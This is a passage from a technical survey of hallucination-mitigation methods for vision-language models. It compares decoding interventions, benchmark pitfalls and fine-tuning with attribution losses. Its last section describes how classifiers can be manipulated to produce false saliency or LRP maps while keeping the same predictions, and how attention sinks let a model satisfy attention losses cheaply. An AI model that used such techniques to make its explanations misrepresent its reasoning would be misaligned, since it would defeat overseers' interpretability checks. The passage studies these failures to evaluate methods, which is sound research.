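The first intervention, Saliency-Guided Rejection Sampling (SGRS), draws a candidate from the most probable tokens. If the candidate's saliency is below α times the recent average, SGRS rejects it and draws another. If every candidate fails, SGRS writes the one with the highest saliency. The second intervention, Local Coherence Reinforcement (LocoRE), multiplies the next token's attention to the most recent words by 1 + β and needs no gradients.

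Zhang and colleagues found much lower saliency for invented tokens than for correct ones. They studied about 12,000 human-labelled tokens from three LVLMs. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, saliency averaged 0.19 for invented tokens and 0.47 for correct ones. This is surprising, because strengthening the link to earlier words seems the wrong way to counter a language prior. If "A plate of food with broccoli and a" makes "fork" likely, "fork" should have high saliency and pass the test.

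They also report that between 18% and 28% of the tokens with saliency above 0.9 were invented, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.9 is eight standard deviations above the average for invented tokens, so almost none should have scored that high. The two analyses may have used different scales.

LocoRE alone lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S from 48.0% to 38.4%, and adding SGRS brought it to 35.6%. Coverage was 75.4%, about the same as the 75.2% listed for ordinary beam search, which keeps several partial captions and picks the most probable. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full method lowered CHAIR-S from 27.2% to 21.0%. It did not help Intern-VL-13B. CHAIR-S barely changed (45.4% to 45.2%) and CHAIR-I rose from 12.7% to 14.0%, although the published table marks both changes as improvements.

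LocoRE may work for a different reason than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Their formula treats every position after the image tokens as earlier output, but in LLaVA the user's question also comes after the image. LocoRE could therefore be strengthening attention to the question. This would explain how it raised POPE accuracy from 84.0% to 87.3%, even though POPE answers usually start with "yes" or "no", when there is no earlier output to attend to.

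### Guidance inside the attention layers

Jo, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, estimate what the image adds by computing attention twice within each layer. O_full is the normal attention output for the current token, and O_text is the output when the token can't attend to the image. Their method, Attention-space Contrastive Guidance (ACG), amplifies the difference after removing the part that lies along O_text:

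ΔO = O_full − O_text

u = O_text ÷ ‖O_text‖

ΔO⊥ = ΔO − (ΔO · u) u

O_final = O_full + γ · ΔO⊥

Suppose O_text is (2, 0) and O_full is (1, 1). The difference O_full − O_text is (−1, 1), and removing the part along O_text leaves (0, 1). With γ = 2.4, the output becomes (1, 3.4). Without the removal, the output would be (−1.4, 3.4), which strengthens the image component but also reverses the text component.

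O_text only approximates a run without the image, because earlier layers have already mixed image information into the text tokens. When Jo and colleagues compared the approximation with an actual run without the image, about 70% of the ten most probable tokens were the same.

The strength γ matters a great deal. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5 captions of up to 128 tokens. The last column is derived from the CHAIR-I and F1 scores, assuming precision equals 1 − CHAIR-I.

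| γ | CHAIR-S (%) | CHAIR-I (%) | F1 (%) | Average length | Implied coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 47.4 | 12.8 | 77.8 | 91.6 | 70 |
| 2.0 | 33.0 | 8.0 | 79.0 | 82.1 | 69 |
| 2.4 | 21.0 | 4.8 | 74.4 | 72.4 | 61 |
| 3.0 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 51.8 | 25.8 | 35 |

Raising γ from 1.0 to 2.0 reduced CHAIR-S by 14 points with almost no loss of coverage. Raising it to 2.4, the setting Jo and colleagues chose, reduced CHAIR-S further but lowered coverage by about eight points. At 3.0, the captions were so short that their low CHAIR-S means little.

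Whether ACG improves everything at once depends on the baseline. In the main results, where it appears to, the unguided model has a CHAIR-I of 18.3% and an F1 of 70.6%. But in a separate experiment on noisy images, the unguided model had a CHAIR-I of 12.1% and an F1 of 77.6% before noise was added. Against that baseline, the chosen setting lowers F1 by about three points. Jo and colleagues also selected γ on the CHAIR benchmark itself, which probably inflates the scores.

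Tests on LLaVA-NeXT, a later model, used γ = 2.0 and allowed up to 512 tokens. CHAIR-S fell from 31.2% to 25.2% for the 7B version and from 33.8% to 31.0% for the 13B version, and F1 rose for both. These smaller gains are probably closer to what the method can achieve without losing coverage.

### Contrast with a masked image

Contrastive decoding runs the model on the original input and on a damaged version, then favours tokens whose probability depends on the intact input. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Where It Matters*, use attention maps to decide which part of the image to damage. Their method, Visual Evidence-Guided Decoding (VEGD), has four steps:

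1. Before generation, find middle-layer attention heads that attend strongly to the image and concentrate on a few compact areas. Average their maps.
2. Make a second image in which a flat average colour covers every patch with an above-average score.
3. Generate from both images in parallel, using the same earlier words. In the last layers, steer attention towards the marked location in both.
4. Combine the two predictions if they are similar, and emphasise their difference if they are not.

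The steering in step 3 keeps the second run from using other parts of the picture as support. Li and colleagues report fewer hallucinations on CHAIR, POPE and MME across several LVLMs.

Their preliminary analysis of LLaVA-1.5-7B measures how often a misread image causes a false "yes". The model wrongly answered "yes" to 453 of 1,500 POPE questions about absent objects, chosen by adversarial sampling. For each error, they picked the visible object that received the most middle-layer attention relative to its size. In a strict subset of 136 errors, covering that object corrected 23.5% of the answers, while covering an equal area elsewhere corrected 2.2%. So at least a fifth of the errors in this subset depended on a particular wrong object, much as in Si and colleagues' example, where a toilet led the model to report a sink.

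VEGD could make these errors worse. Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 1.0 when the toilet is visible and by 0.25 when it is covered. A simple contrast that doubles the first lead and subtracts the second gives a lead of 1.75, so the model becomes more confident that there is a sink. VEGD's localisation also relies on middle-layer attention, so it may well select the toilet as the evidence.

Captions pose a further problem because VEGD computes its map once, from the user's request, and uses it for every word of the caption. Unlike a POPE question, a request such as "Please describe this image in detail" doesn't name an object to look for.

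### When a correction harms a right word

Some interventions lower recall by making a model deny objects that are there. On POPE questions with randomly chosen absent objects, ACG raised LLaVA-1.5's precision from 89.7% to 95.9% but lowered its recall from 89.0% to 80.0%, and overall accuracy fell by about one point. With Qwen-VL, ACG instead raised recall from 74.5% to 83.9% and lowered precision from 98.5% to 93.8%.

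Part of the explanation may be where the extra attention goes. Si and colleagues found that boosting attention to the regions the model already attended to most made it more likely to say that an object was present, while boosting attention to the regions it attended to least made it more likely to say "absent". An intervention can therefore improve a benchmark score by offsetting a model's existing tendency towards "yes" or "no", without improving object recognition. Adding attention also doesn't help when the model already attends strongly to the image, as in the error that Cao and colleagues traced to a layer where image attention was at its peak.

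Text-based corrections can fail too. Zhang and colleagues lowered CHAIR-S further, to 30.0%, by raising α from 0.6 to 0.9, but they warn that the stricter threshold can reject correct tokens and make the text less natural. They also show a high-saliency error that their method accepted. Setting β to 1.0 cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE accuracy to 57.8% and raised its CHAIR-I to 20.9%, worse than with no intervention. In one place the paper recommends β = 1.2, which must be a mistake because the successful runs used 0.15 or 0.20.

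LIME optimises every token, including words such as "a" and "of", for which the language prior is usually right. Restricting the optimisation to words likely to name objects would save time and leave most of the grammar unchanged. Allouche and Keshet varied the number of rounds and the layers, but not which tokens they corrected.

### Temporary correction compared with fine-tuning

A user can weaken a temporary correction, switch it off for one image or remove it altogether, and the original model stays intact. Fine-tuning can alter behaviour on unrelated tasks, and reversing it requires keeping a copy of the old parameters or storing the changes separately, as a LoRA adapter does.

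Choosing the settings for temporary methods still requires some labelled data. The best γ for ACG was 2.4 for LLaVA-1.5, 1.4 for Qwen-VL and 0.3 for MiniGPT-4. Jo and colleagues needed object labels to see when hallucination fell and coverage collapsed. The methods also require access to the model's attention or stored values, which a commercial service may not provide.

They also add work to every caption:

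| Method | Signal | What it changes | Time compared with normal generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, seven rounds | relevance of image and text tokens | stored keys and values | 9.4 times |
| SGRS with LocoRE | gradient-weighted attention to earlier words | choice of token, attention to recent words | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| LocoRE alone | none | attention to recent words | less than 1.02 times |
| ACG, all layers | attention output with and without the image | attention output | 1.19 times |
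| ACG, first eight layers | attention output with and without the image | attention output | 1.05 times |
| VEGD | maps from selected attention heads | a second image, late-layer attention, final prediction | two parallel runs and one extra pass |

The ACG figures are times per image, and they look better partly because guided captions are shorter. Per word, the version for all layers took 0.05 seconds, compared with 0.03 for normal generation. Jo and colleagues found that two earlier methods that run the model twice took 2.0 and 2.3 times as long as normal generation, so VEGD probably takes about that long too.

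Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation at the start but need not slow the model afterwards. SARGO, for example, had a model write eight descriptions of each of 10,000 photographs. LIME adds about 8.4 times the normal generation time to each caption, so after roughly 9,500 captions it would have added as much time as writing those 80,000 descriptions. SARGO's parameter updates take further computation, which moves the break-even point later. Someone captioning a few hundred images might still prefer LIME, but a service that captions millions would not. The extra time per caption would matter much less with ACG or LocoRE.

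The model also learns nothing from a temporary correction. LIME discards its adjustments after each token, so it has to solve the same problem again the next time it arises.

Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between temporary correction and fine-tuning on LLaVA-1.5-7B, although the two fine-tuned models they list do not use attribution. SGRS with LocoRE, a temporary correction, had a CHAIR-S of 35.6% and coverage of 75.4%. Reverse-VLM, a fine-tuned model, had almost the same scores (35.3% and 75.2%), but its captions were shorter, with an average length of 70.4 compared with 98.2. CCA-LLaVA, the other fine-tuned model, had a CHAIR-S of 43.0% and coverage of 80.4%. On these scores, temporary correction can compete with fine-tuning.

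## Measuring hallucination together with coverage and fluency

A captioner can get a better CHAIR score by describing less of the picture. Several of the methods in earlier sections also shortened captions or lowered coverage, so a lower hallucination score alone does not show that a model has become more accurate.

### Fewer mentions, lower CHAIR

Suppose an image contains 10 objects, and a caption names 8 of them and invents 2. Someone could edit the caption in two ways:

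| Caption | Real objects | Invented objects | CHAIR-I | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 8 | 2 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| four mentions cut, including both inventions | 6 | 0 | 0% | 60% | 75% |
| only the two inventions cut | 8 | 0 | 0% | 80% | 89% |

Both edits have a perfect CHAIR score, but one also loses a quarter of the correct content. F1, which here combines precision (1 − CHAIR-I) with coverage, falls for that edit and rises for the other.

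CHAIR-S depends on length even if the model cuts mentions at random. If each mention has an independent probability q of being invented, a caption with n mentions contains at least one invention with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 5%, CHAIR-S is 40% for captions with ten mentions and 23% for captions with five. Halving the number of mentions nearly halves CHAIR-S, although each mention is still just as likely to be hallucinated.

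In practice CHAIR-I also falls with shorter captions, because invented objects tend to come late. Sandhu and colleagues stopped the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B after 64, 80 or 128 tokens. CHAIR-S was 28.0%, 36.5% and 51.3%, and CHAIR-I was 10.7%, 13.8% and 17.9%. If the model always takes the most probable token, the caption stopped at 128 tokens begins with the one stopped at 64, so more than 17.9% of the objects mentioned after token 64 must have been invented.

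This problem mostly affects long captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious correlation between average caption length and hallucination across the recurrent captioners of 2018, which wrote only short sentences.

### Stopping early

The clearest evidence on stopping comes from EOS, an earlier training method that Shen and colleagues used for comparison. Ordinary training lowers the probability of the end marker at every position before the reference caption ends. EOS leaves the end marker out of the loss at those positions, so training no longer discourages the model from stopping early. The table shows results for ordinary training first, then EOS. FaithScore separately measures how many of a caption's individual claims agree with the image.

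| Model and training examples | Length | CHAIR-S (%) | Coverage (%) | FaithScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 23,000 | 102 → 63 | 54.2 → 30.2 | 78.3 → 69.2 | 86.1 → 89.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 150,000 | 105 → 57 | 57.0 → 24.4 | 78.7 → 66.9 | 85.8 → 90.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, 23,000 | 105 → 75 | 54.6 → 39.4 | 77.3 → 71.9 | 86.6 → 88.8 |
| PaliGemma-3B, 23,000 | 101 → 42 | 51.0 → 15.8 | 76.3 → 56.1 | 88.4 → 93.6 |
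| Bunny-8B, 71,000 | 350 → 312 | 44.4 → 40.8 | 74.4 → 74.5 | 87.8 → 88.2 |

PaliGemma's CHAIR-S fell by more than two-thirds, but its captions also covered about a quarter fewer real objects. FaithScore improved too, but both metrics check only what a caption contains, so their agreement doesn't rule out an effect of caption length. Bunny's captions became only slightly shorter, and its CHAIR-S fell by only 3.6 points.

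Shen and colleagues' own token weighting kept captions at nearly the same length, which makes its smaller gains more credible. But they also lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S from 57.0% to 50.4%, with coverage of 78.3%, by removing a random 20% of the training data and training normally. Emphasising image-negative tokens on the full data lowered it to 48.8%, with coverage of 77.6%. Random removal, which uses no attribution, thus achieved about four-fifths of the improvement. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a fall of several points in CHAIR-S is weak evidence for any particular explanation.

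Preference training, which teaches a model to favour better descriptions over worse ones, shows a similar trade-off. Li and colleagues compared SARGO with three preference-training methods on Qwen3-VL-4B. These methods lowered CHAIR-S from 55.0% to 44.0–48.3%, but also reduced coverage on AMBER from 74.2% to 66.6–68.8%.

SARGO's reward discourages this by reducing the credit for accuracy in proportion to the coverage lost relative to the original model's description. In the example above, if no caption is penalized for length or repetition, the original caption scores 0.53, the one with four mentions cut scores 0.44, and the one without the two inventions scores 0.65. Cutting too much therefore scores worse than leaving both errors in. The separate length penalty is lenient, since it applies only to descriptions shorter than 35% of the original.

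The value of coverage depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which some people with visual impairments preferred complete captions and others preferred correct ones.

### Fluency, similar wording and information

Papers often use "quality" or "fluency" for three different things. Grammatical fluency is whether the text is well formed, which a person can judge without seeing the image. Similarity to human captions is how closely the wording matches theirs, which CIDEr and similar scores measure. Informativeness is how much the caption tells a reader that is true of the image, and coverage measures only the part that concerns listed objects.

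An example from Rohrbach and colleagues shows that a caption with a hallucinated object can score higher than a correct one. For a photograph without a bench, one captioner wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" and another wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone." Both captions are easy to read. The correct one had a CIDEr score of 0.54 and the one with the invented bench 0.87, presumably because more of its wording matched the reference captions.

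Across individual captions from three recurrent captioners, CIDEr's correlation with the absence of invented objects was only 0.19 to 0.26. The correlation was 0.17 to 0.24 for METEOR, another measure of similar wording, and 0.22 to 0.32 for SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in the captions. All three correlations were weakest for TopDown, which hallucinated least of the three captioners.

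Training a captioner to maximise CIDEr can make it hallucinate more. Such training raised TopDown's CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised its CHAIR-S from 8.4% to 13.6%. Rohrbach and colleagues tested five captioners with and without CIDEr training. Three hallucinated more with it, one hallucinated less and one had the same CHAIR-S.

A low CIDEr score doesn't necessarily mean poor language either. Rohrbach and colleagues also tested a captioner trained to write sentences that a second network could not distinguish from human ones. Its CIDEr was 79.3, compared with 100.4 for the ordinary version, but people in an earlier study had rated the two versions' sentences similar in quality. The captioner trained this way also hallucinated less, with a CHAIR-S of 8.2% compared with 10.7%.

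To see which scores reflect people's preferences, Rohrbach and colleagues had three crowdworkers rate each of five captions for 500 images. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with CIDEr and 0.32 with the sum of CIDEr and 1 − CHAIR-S. CHAIR therefore captures something that CIDEr leaves out, but even the combined score explains little of what people prefer.

Sun and colleagues base their claim that LRP-inference fine-tuning maintains fluency on CIDEr and similar scores, so their evidence concerns wording. An invented object can also affect the rest of a sentence. When Rohrbach and colleagues prevented TopDown from writing absent objects, the words after the blocked word changed in 47.3% of cases.

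### Errors that CHAIR does not count

CHAIR covers 80 types of object. An invented lamp post or waterfall has no effect on the score, and neither does a wrong colour, number or position. "A red dog under a table" would count as correct for a brown dog on top of one. Vague wording is not penalised either. When Rohrbach and colleagues stopped TopDown from calling an animal a "cat", it wrote "A black and white animal laying on the ground", which contains no listed object. The new caption also left out the frisbee that the original had correctly mentioned.

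Incomplete labels cause the opposite error by making correct words count as hallucinations. MSCOCO's object outlines include dining tables but not coffee tables, although a captioner may call either one a "table". Human captions often skip objects that are plainly visible. Rohrbach and colleagues combined both sources because using either one alone produced these errors. Any object missing from both still counts as hallucinated, and longer descriptions give a model more chances to mention one.

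These gaps can affect comparisons between methods as well as absolute scores. If training leads a captioner to mention fewer listed objects and describe more colours and positions, CHAIR may fall while the number of false statements stays the same.

### "Yes" answers and POPE accuracy

POPE avoids the problem of caption length, but a model's tendency to answer "yes" or "no" can distort its results. Let h be the share of present objects that the model affirms and f the share of absent objects that it affirms. Half of POPE's questions are about each kind, so

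accuracy = (h + 1 − f) ÷ 2

rate of "yes" answers = (h + f) ÷ 2

If a model answers "no" too often, making it answer "yes" more readily can raise h by more than f. Accuracy then improves even though the model recognises objects no better than before.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested whether this explains the success of contrastive decoding. They studied visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which adds noise to the second copy of the image, and self-introspective decoding (SID), which keeps only the image tokens that receive little attention. With a contrast strength of α, the score for each possible answer is

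z_contrast = z(original) + α · [z(original) − z(damaged)]

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "no" more often when its input was damaged, so subtracting that prediction pushes the final answer towards "yes". If "no" leads "yes" by 0.5 with the clear image and by 2 with the noisy one, the contrast with α = 1 puts "yes" ahead by 1, whether or not the object is there.

For comparison, Yin and colleagues used a rule that answers "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. The last two columns below follow from the accuracies and "yes" rates they report for LLaVA-1.5-7B (all figures in per cent).

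| Questions and method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Present objects affirmed | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MSCOCO, random absent objects** | | | | |
| greedy decoding | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| "yes" when close | 89.6 | 44.2 | 83.8 | 4.6 |
| **GQA, adversarial absent objects** | | | | |
| greedy decoding | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |

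On MSCOCO, VCD raised accuracy, but the model also answered "yes" for almost four times as many absent objects. The simple rule raised accuracy more than VCD did. On GQA, where the model already answered "yes" slightly too often, VCD lowered accuracy.

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. From layer 8 onwards, a simple classifier could tell from the model's hidden states whether the object was present, but VCD's adjustment did not reflect this information. It pushed 96.5% of the false "yes" answers further towards "yes". Adding one constant to every "yes" score gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested. They chose the constant on the test questions, but fitting a single number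 to 9,000 questions carries little risk of overfitting.

Their conclusion that the adjustments carry no useful signal is too strong for SID, whose adjustment separated correct from false "yes" answers with an AUC of 0.69. However, the adjustment moved both groups towards "yes" on average, so it did not correct the false answers.

On POPE's adversarial questions, Jo and colleagues' attribution method, ACG, lowered LLaVA-1.5's rate of "yes" answers from about 60% to 47% and raised accuracy from 79.1% to 83.2%. On the random questions, the model was already balanced, answering "yes" about 50% of the time. ACG lowered that rate to 42% and slightly reduced accuracy. A good part of ACG's average gain may therefore come from a general shift towards answering "no".

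LIME does better on this check. Allouche and Keshet's accuracy and F1 scores imply that, on the random questions, LIME raised the share of present objects LLaVA-1.5-7B affirmed from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of absent ones from 10% to 5%. Simply answering "yes" or "no" more often could not improve both rates. But their unedited model scored only 83.5%, while Yin and colleagues and Jo and colleagues report 87.1% and 89.4% for greedy decoding on questions of this type, so a weak baseline may account for part of LIME's gain.

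### Contrastive decoding and greedy captions

Many contrastive methods draw each word at random from the model's probabilities and compare their results with ordinary sampling. They also exclude any word whose probability is less than β times that of the most probable word. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, "no" had a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. With the usual β of 0.1, the cut-off is 9.12%, which excludes "yes", so the model always answers "no", the correct answer. The constraint makes sampling behave much like greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word.

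Yin and colleagues tested three models on GQA questions with this constraint but without any contrast. The constraint alone produced about half to nine-tenths of VCD's improvement over sampling, which is substantial but less than the "nearly all" they claim.

Bendre and colleagues extended the test to captions. Each cell gives CHAIR-S and CHAIR-I in per cent:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
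|---|---|---|---|
| sampling | 57.4 / 17.3 | 31.2 / 10.4 | 33.5 / 9.1 |
| VCD with sampling | 57.2 / 17.4 | 28.8 / 8.9 | 33.5 / 9.5 |
| sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4 / 16.3 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 29.7 / 8.4 |
| greedy decoding | 50.0 / 13.9 | 22.8 / 7.3 | 29.4 / 8.1 |

Replacing VCD's adjustment with random numbers of similar size, while keeping the constraint, gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a CHAIR-S of 51.4%, almost six points lower than with VCD. VCD therefore failed a test similar to a random-map control.

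Comparing VCD under sampling with plain greedy decoding changes both the method and the decoding strategy, so tests that use greedy decoding throughout are fairer. In Yin and colleagues' test, VCD raised CHAIR-S from 21.6% to 25.4%. Shen and colleagues found that VCD increased CHAIR-S in four of five settings, even though they reported its best result from several noise levels. Jo and colleagues found that VCD improved CHAIR-S slightly with a limit of 128 tokens (56.2% to 55.0%) but worsened it with a limit of 64 (25.2% to 27.2%).

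There is little evidence that VCD reduces invented objects in captions when the baseline is greedy decoding. But the tables of CHAIR scores in the two critical papers list neither coverage nor caption length, so part of greedy decoding's advantage could come from shorter captions.

### Checks on the main methods

The table shows which checks researchers have run for the main attribution methods. "Random control" includes random regions, tokens or heads. A question mark means the point is still open, and a dash means the check does not apply to short answers.

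| Method | Coverage reported | Length controlled | Fluency judged by people | Random control | Second model family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-inference fine-tuning | no | ? | no | no | no, only LSTM decoders |
| HINT, for captions | ? | ? | ? | only for question answering | ? |
| Self-critical reasoning | – | – | – | yes | ? |
| VPPO, PGPO and PEAR | ? | ? | ? | yes for VPPO | ? |
| Image-negative emphasis | yes | yes, nearly equal lengths | no | random data removal only | yes |
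| SARGO | yes | partly, through the reward | ? | ? | yes |
| Fine-tuning of selected heads | yes | partly, through token limits | no | yes | no |
| LIME | yes | partly, through a token limit | no | only on POPE | yes |
| SGRS with LocoRE | yes | ? | ? | ? | yes |
| ACG | through F1 | partly, through token limits | ? | ? | yes |

A token limit only partly controls caption length, because it cuts off long captions without lengthening short ones. With a limit of 64 tokens, Sandhu and colleagues' adapter still produced little more than half as many words as the original model.

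SARGO reduced hallucination without a loss of coverage in two model families, and LIME did the same on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though the reduction was smaller. Several other methods reduced hallucination at least partly because their captions mentioned less.

None of these methods has a confirmed human rating of its captions' fluency, so it is still unproven that fluency survives. Individual examples give some reason for concern. Sandhu and colleagues describe their method's caption of a kitchen as shorter and less fluent than the original, and one of LIME's sample captions contains an ungrammatical phrase. Mild interventions probably leave grammar largely intact, since the language model still supplies most of the words, but this is only an expectation. A test could have people rate pairs of captions of equal length, first for fluency without the picture and then for accuracy and usefulness with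 it.

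## Overfitting to the explanation method

Once the training loss includes the attribution map, a captioner can lower the loss by using better evidence, or it can overfit to the explanation method by changing the map while using the same evidence as before. Its maps therefore may not show whether it now relies more on the image. A reduction in invented objects without a loss of coverage does not show this either.

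### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose a captioner scores the word "fork" from two binary inputs. Input a is 1 if the earlier words mention a plate of food, and input b is 1 if the image shows a fork. The two inputs are always equal in the training data, so the functions 2a, 2b and a + b give the same score on every training example, and the ordinary loss cannot distinguish them. But their gradients differ, so a gradient map would attribute "fork" entirely to the text for 2a, entirely to the image for 2b, and equally to both for a + b. The last row of the table adds a more complicated function, where u = b − a.

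| Function | Gradient in training (text, image) | Score if a = b = 1 | Score if a = 1, b = 0 | Score if a = 0, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2b | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| a + b | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2a + 2u · exp(−100u²) | (0, 2) | 2 | about 2 | about 0 |

A loss that rewards attribution to the image would favour 2b over 2a. If every future picture also has both the plate and the fork or neither, choosing 2b improves only the map and leaves the captions the same. But if a later picture shows a plate of food without a fork, 2a wrongly mentions a fork and 2b does not. Choosing 2b then improves the captions, even though no test on data like the training data could have detected the difference. The best argument for training on explanations is that, as in this case, the map loss can supply information that the captions lack.

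The function in the last row has the same map as 2b on all the training data but behaves like 2a as soon as the inputs differ. Its extra term has a nonzero slope where a equals b but vanishes when a and b are far apart. A gradient describes only small changes around an example, so a model trained with a loss on the gradient can still ignore the image when the change is large.

### Changing the map but not the prediction

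Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that functions like the one in the last row exist for nearly any classifier. They assume that each input has D numbers but that the data varies in only d directions at any point, with d much smaller than D. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, but realistic photographs vary in far fewer ways. Training determines how the classifier responds to those variations but doesn't constrain its slope in other directions. Someone can therefore choose any target map and construct a second classifier that has identical outputs on the data but produces maps close to the target. If the values in both maps lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error between them is at most d/D. The theorem covers gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and LRP with the epsilon rule.

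Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The bank adds a third input, taxes, which always equal 0.4 times income. It then adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so the explanation barely shows the discrimination.

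Anders and colleagues trained copies of small image classifiers to keep their original outputs while producing explanation maps in the shape of the number 42. On test images, the maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single manipulated model produced false maps for plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input and integrated gradients, so averaging gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, gave no protection.

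Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already found a similar effect in three larger classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They fine-tuned each one on its ordinary loss plus a penalty on its LRP or Grad-CAM maps, and HINT combines its two losses in the same way. One version of the penalty pushed every map towards the border of the image, wherever the object was. The table shows the share of 10,000 validation images whose maps came close enough to this false target to pass the researchers' threshold.

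| Classifier | Method in the penalty | Maps fooled, same method (%) | Maps fooled, other method (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | LRP | 87.5 | 0.8 | 72.4 → 71.8 |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 5.8 | 72.4 → 71.5 |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 83.2 | 42.1 | 76.1 → 73.0 |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 97.3 | 0.8 | 76.1 → 74.2 |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 26.6 | 35.7 | 74.4 → 72.5 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 81.8 | 0.4 | 74.4 → 73.7 |

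Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 3.1 points, so the predictions changed slightly. Some targets were harder to reach than others. In pictures containing both an elephant and a fire engine, another penalty swapped VGG19's LRP maps for the two objects about 95% of the time, but it never succeeded with DenseNet121.

A changed map could mean that the classifier had started to use other evidence. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet121 that they had trained to give low Grad-CAM scores to the regions that used to score highest. They perturbed parts of each image in the order of importance given by a map and measured the effect on the prediction. Following the original classifier's map degraded the predictions of the original and manipulated classifiers almost equally, while following the manipulated map did less damage than a random order. The manipulated classifier was therefore still using the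 old evidence, and its new map was false.

Both studies used image classifiers and deliberately aimed for false maps. Explanation-guided fine-tuning usually aims for maps that highlight the right object, and a model can produce these by using the object. The experiments therefore show that a model can satisfy a map loss without changing the evidence it uses, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. In a closer parallel, Elisha and colleagues found that maps could come to match concept masks while accuracy dropped severely.

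As a defence, Anders and colleagues propose removing the parts of a map that lie in directions along which the data never varies. Their projected maps were considerably harder to manipulate, but the fork example shows a drawback for captioners. The data there varies only in the direction (1, 1), and projecting any of the four gradients onto it gives (1, 1). Training can no longer manipulate the map, but the map also no longer shows whether "fork" came from the text or the image, which is the information needed to detect a language prior. The method also takes a lot of computation. Estimating the directions for CIFAR10, a dataset of very small photographs, took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

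### Artefacts of the explanation method and the model

A map can also mislead without manipulation. An explanation artefact is a feature of the map that comes from the explanation method or the model's architecture rather than from the evidence the model uses. If a training loss includes such a map, the model may learn to adjust the artefact.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained classifier's parameters with random values, or trained the classifier on random labels, and checked whether its maps changed. According to Heo and colleagues, the maps from some popular methods changed too little, which suggests that they depended little on the model's learning. Such maps might do little more than trace edges in the picture. Grad-CAM passed the checks, but Heo and colleagues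 still fooled it. Passing shows that a map depends on the model's parameters, but the map can still be false after the model is fine-tuned.

LRP's rules can make a map less sensitive to the model. Sun and colleagues set α = 0 in the convolutional layers of their image encoder, so each of these layers divides relevance in proportion to the positive contributions alone. Two layers that differ only in their negative weights would divide relevance in the same proportions, even though they might respond very differently to a picture.

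Binder and colleagues (2023) replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that randomisation tests can mislead. A map of pure noise can pass despite being useless, because it changes completely whenever the parameters do. An accurate map can also fail, because the tests often randomise a network from the top down, which at first leaves the lower layers intact. A shape that strongly activates those layers will probably still have a large effect on the output, so an accurate map of the partly randomised network should still highlight it.

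Binder helped develop LRP and co-wrote the LRP-inference paper, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Sun and colleagues similarly argue for judging explanation methods by several criteria. They point out that LRP and guided backpropagation gave more coherent explanations of MRI scans than other gradient-based methods, despite failing certain sanity checks. Coherent maps can still be inaccurate, and deletion tests are stronger evidence.

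In LVLMs, the best-known artefact is the attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little to the meaning. In *SAGE*, Shukla and Kira (2026) attribute sinks to the softmax function, which forces the attention weights to add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. The excess attention often goes to the first tokens in the sequence, which are visible at every step, and to full stops and commas.

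Attention sinks give a model an easy way to satisfy a loss on attention. Suppose a full stop receives a weight of 0.6, a patch of blank wall 0.1 and a patch showing a dog 0.3, and the value vectors of the full stop and the wall are close to zero. If fine-tuning moves 0.5 from the full stop to the wall, the image's share of attention rises from 40% to 90%. A loss that rewards attention to the image would improve greatly, but the output would hardly change, because the dog still has a weight of 0.3 and the other two contribute almost nothing.

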